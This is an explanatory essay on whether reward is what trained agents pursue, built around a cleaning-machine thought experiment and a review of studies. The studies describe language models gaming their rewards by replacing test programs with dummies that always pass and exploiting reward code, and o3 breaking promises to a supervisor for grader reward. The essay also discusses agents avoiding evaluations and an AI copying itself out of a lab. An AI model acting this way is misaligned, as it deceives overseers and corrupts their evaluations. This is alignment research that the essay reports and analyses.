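In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from its results, without a model of the world. The question is harder to settle for agents that plan. A program that searches through possible futures and scores each with the true reward function pursues reward by construction, but people disagree about how many agents work that way. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods.

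In *Reward Function Design*, Steve Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be aligned, describes a different kind of planner. Such agents usually judge a plan with a learned estimate of its value, not with the reward function itself. For example, a person who has never taken an addictive drug may refuse it for fear of addiction. The drug would be highly rewarding, but the person acts on their estimate that taking it would be bad.

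The machine with the bag of dirt also relied on a learned estimate, but its estimate favoured dumping the dirt. The machine rated each floor by the reward still to come, which is higher for a dirty floor than for a clean one. If it had learned to rate plans by whether the floor ended up clean, it would not have dumped the dirt. Either estimate would have led it to clean every dirty floor in training, so no one could tell from its training record which one it had learned.

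In a reply to Christiano, Byrnes wrote that after a few early successes an agent might come to want task completion, reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. An agent that already wanted task completion and understood its situation might avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

An agent can correct its estimate of a plan by carrying it out. Byrnes warns that the correction comes too late for some plans, such as an AI copying itself out of a laboratory. When the machine dumps a load of dirt, the correction comes in time, but it helps only if the reward is right. The two-sided gap reward teaches the machine to stop dumping, whereas the one-sided reward reinforces dumping on every round. Byrnes expects continued training to fit an agent's motives more and more closely to its reward, including the reward's mistakes. A liking for clean floors might therefore not last long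 once the machine had started dumping.

Even an agent that wants reward may have no use for a gap, depending on which reward it wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an agent that wants the most reward over a whole episode from one that wants the highest return on its present action. Under the self-correction reward of Kumar and colleagues, the first agent would make an error on purpose to collect the bonus for correcting it. The second would not, because that bonus never counted towards the first answer.

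Redwood Research argues that training may favour goals like these because a single goal that works in every training situation is strengthened in all of them. By the same argument, training may favour an agent that wants to be deployed and will give up reward to make that happen. Such an agent might leave a gap closed, even when opening it would earn more reward, if it expected its developers to reject a model that opened one.

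### Three things an agent might want

An agent doesn't have to care about reward to keep reopening a gap. If training has made it like the activity of cleaning, as Turner's account allows, it has a reason to make a mess so that it can clean it up.

Byrnes illustrates the difference between wanting an outcome and wanting a process with a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. A customer who wants a particular pizza is wasting money, but one who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth is getting cheap entertainment.

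Three hypothetical cleaning machines are in identical rooms. One wants the floor to be dirty, one wants to be cleaning, and one wants the floor to be clean. Each receives three offers: a coating that would remove the dirt and keep the floor clean forever, a bag of extra dirt, and an open door to a dirty room. Nobody rewards them during the test, and no choice takes any effort.

| What the machine wants | Permanent coating | Bag of dirt | Dirty room next door |
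|---|---|---|---|
| A dirty floor | Refuses it | Dumps the dirt and leaves it | Leaves the room dirty |
| To be cleaning | Refuses it, unless there is enough to clean elsewhere | Dumps the dirt, cleans it up and repeats | Goes in and cleans |
| A clean floor | Accepts it | Leaves the bag closed | Cleans it, if it cares about floors in general |

No single offer is enough to tell the machines apart. The first two may both refuse the coating, but only one of them cleans up after emptying the bag. The last two may both clean the room next door, but only the machine that wants clean floors would also want a coating for that room. The starlings that preferred the key they had used when hungry never received an offer like the bag of dirt, so their choices don't show which machine they resembled.

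The test has to be free of reward because a machine that wanted only reward would behave like the second one for as long as cleaning was rewarded. Similarly, a rat farmer breeds rats without liking either rats or killing them. An experimenter could identify such a machine by offering it a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. Turner uses this choice to define an agent that optimises reward. He suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, which suggests that people's wants are not all about outcomes.

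If a machine is trained only on dirty floors, cleaning and a clean floor always come together, so the training gives no reason to expect the second machine over the third. A liking for dirt itself seems less likely, because the reward arrives as the dirt disappears. Dirt does predict reward, so a machine might learn to seek it out, but a machine that then cleaned it up would belong in the second row.

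### Avoiding the evaluation

A gap can also persist because the agent avoids finding out about it. Byrnes gives the example of an animal that feels bad when it sees a big spider. If it feels bad only while it sees the spider, it will learn to close its eyes. The danger remains, but the animal no longer receives the signal that would make it act.

Suppose a machine faces five units of dirt, removes one at each step and receives a level penalty for whatever dirt it sees. At γ = 0.9, its total discounted penalty is about 9.0 if it cleans with its camera on and zero if it switches the camera off. Under the one-sided gap reward, the same cleaning would earn about 4.1 with the camera on and nothing with it off. An agent has a reason to avoid evaluations that can only lower its total reward and to seek out those that can only raise it.

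The evading machine doesn't benefit from the dirt. It would accept the permanent coating, provided it didn't have to look at the floor first, and it would have no reason to empty the bag. It would stay out of the dirty room, whereas a machine that wanted to be cleaning would go in. Someone who saw only the neglected floor could still mistake it for a machine that wants dirt. Making the camera impossible to switch off would reveal the difference, because the evader would start cleaning to reduce its penalty, while a machine that wanted dirt would not.

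Byrnes's remedy is a penalty that also applies when the animal believes a spider is nearby. Most artificial rewards have nothing similar, because they depend only on visible behaviour and its results. Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is then indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, and that sufficiently capable agents will learn to avoid getting caught.

### Models trained on rewards they could game

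In several recent experiments, researchers trained language models on rewards that the models could get by cheating, then tested them in new settings. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied programming tasks. Both models learned many ways to cheat without being told how, including replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

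The trained models also cheated more than untrained ones in unfamiliar settings, but unevenly. In a maze task, a model could search the files for the program that calculated its reward and exploit it. The models rarely found the program, but they succeeded when they did. More often, they tried one exploit and stopped, or didn't look for any. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive for reward. They caution that nearly all the tasks involved software and that longer training might have changed the result.

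Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on some of the same tasks. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on new coding problems that no honest solution could pass, but only slightly on two other tests. Models that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat. The tendency varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that when nobody asked them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS models used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen models in fewer than 5%.

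A failing test is a gap between what a program does and what the test requires, and these models closed the measured gap as quickly as they could. They most resemble the machine that wants a clean floor, with a passing test in place of the clean floor. But the training rewarded passing rather than improvement, so they had nothing to gain from keeping a test failing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether a model would change its behaviour if it came to believe that something else earned reward. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader (the program that scores a model in training) rewards finishing tasks by any means, while company leaders insist on honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.

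Højmark and colleagues tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
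| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. In similar tests of programming style, conflicts involving the grader's preferences had more effect as training went on, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, had roughly the same effect throughout. This suggests that the late version had not just become better at absorbing documents.

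Training on hackable tasks also increased this sensitivity. On one choice of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original GPT-OSS-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 points to 15. Yudelson and Ivanov found no general drive for reward in the same two original models. Both findings can be true, because a model can follow a preference it already knows about without searching hard for one it doesn't. The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

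*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of o3, in which a user's instruction and a hint about reward called for different numbers. Versions from later in training followed the hint more often, and some still did so when the prompt warned that a person would review their reasoning. The model also followed the hint when it mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss", so it was not just copying whatever the hint contained. In the comments, researchers disagreed about whether o3 sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

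A model's stated reasons may not settle that question. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Models that had earlier learned rules against causing harm prefaced 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for a model without that training. The rewarded behaviour was the same, but the models' justifications depended on their earlier training.

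A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader has no fixed preference for keeping or closing gaps. It would try to remove every bug if it believed the grader counted the bugs left at the end, and it might plant one if it believed the grader rewarded each repair. Kumar and colleagues' mathematics model did not learn to plant errors even though it received a bonus for repairs, but its instructions were only to correct mistakes and did not mention the bonus. The o3 experiments did change what a model believed about its reward, but none offered it a reward for repairs.
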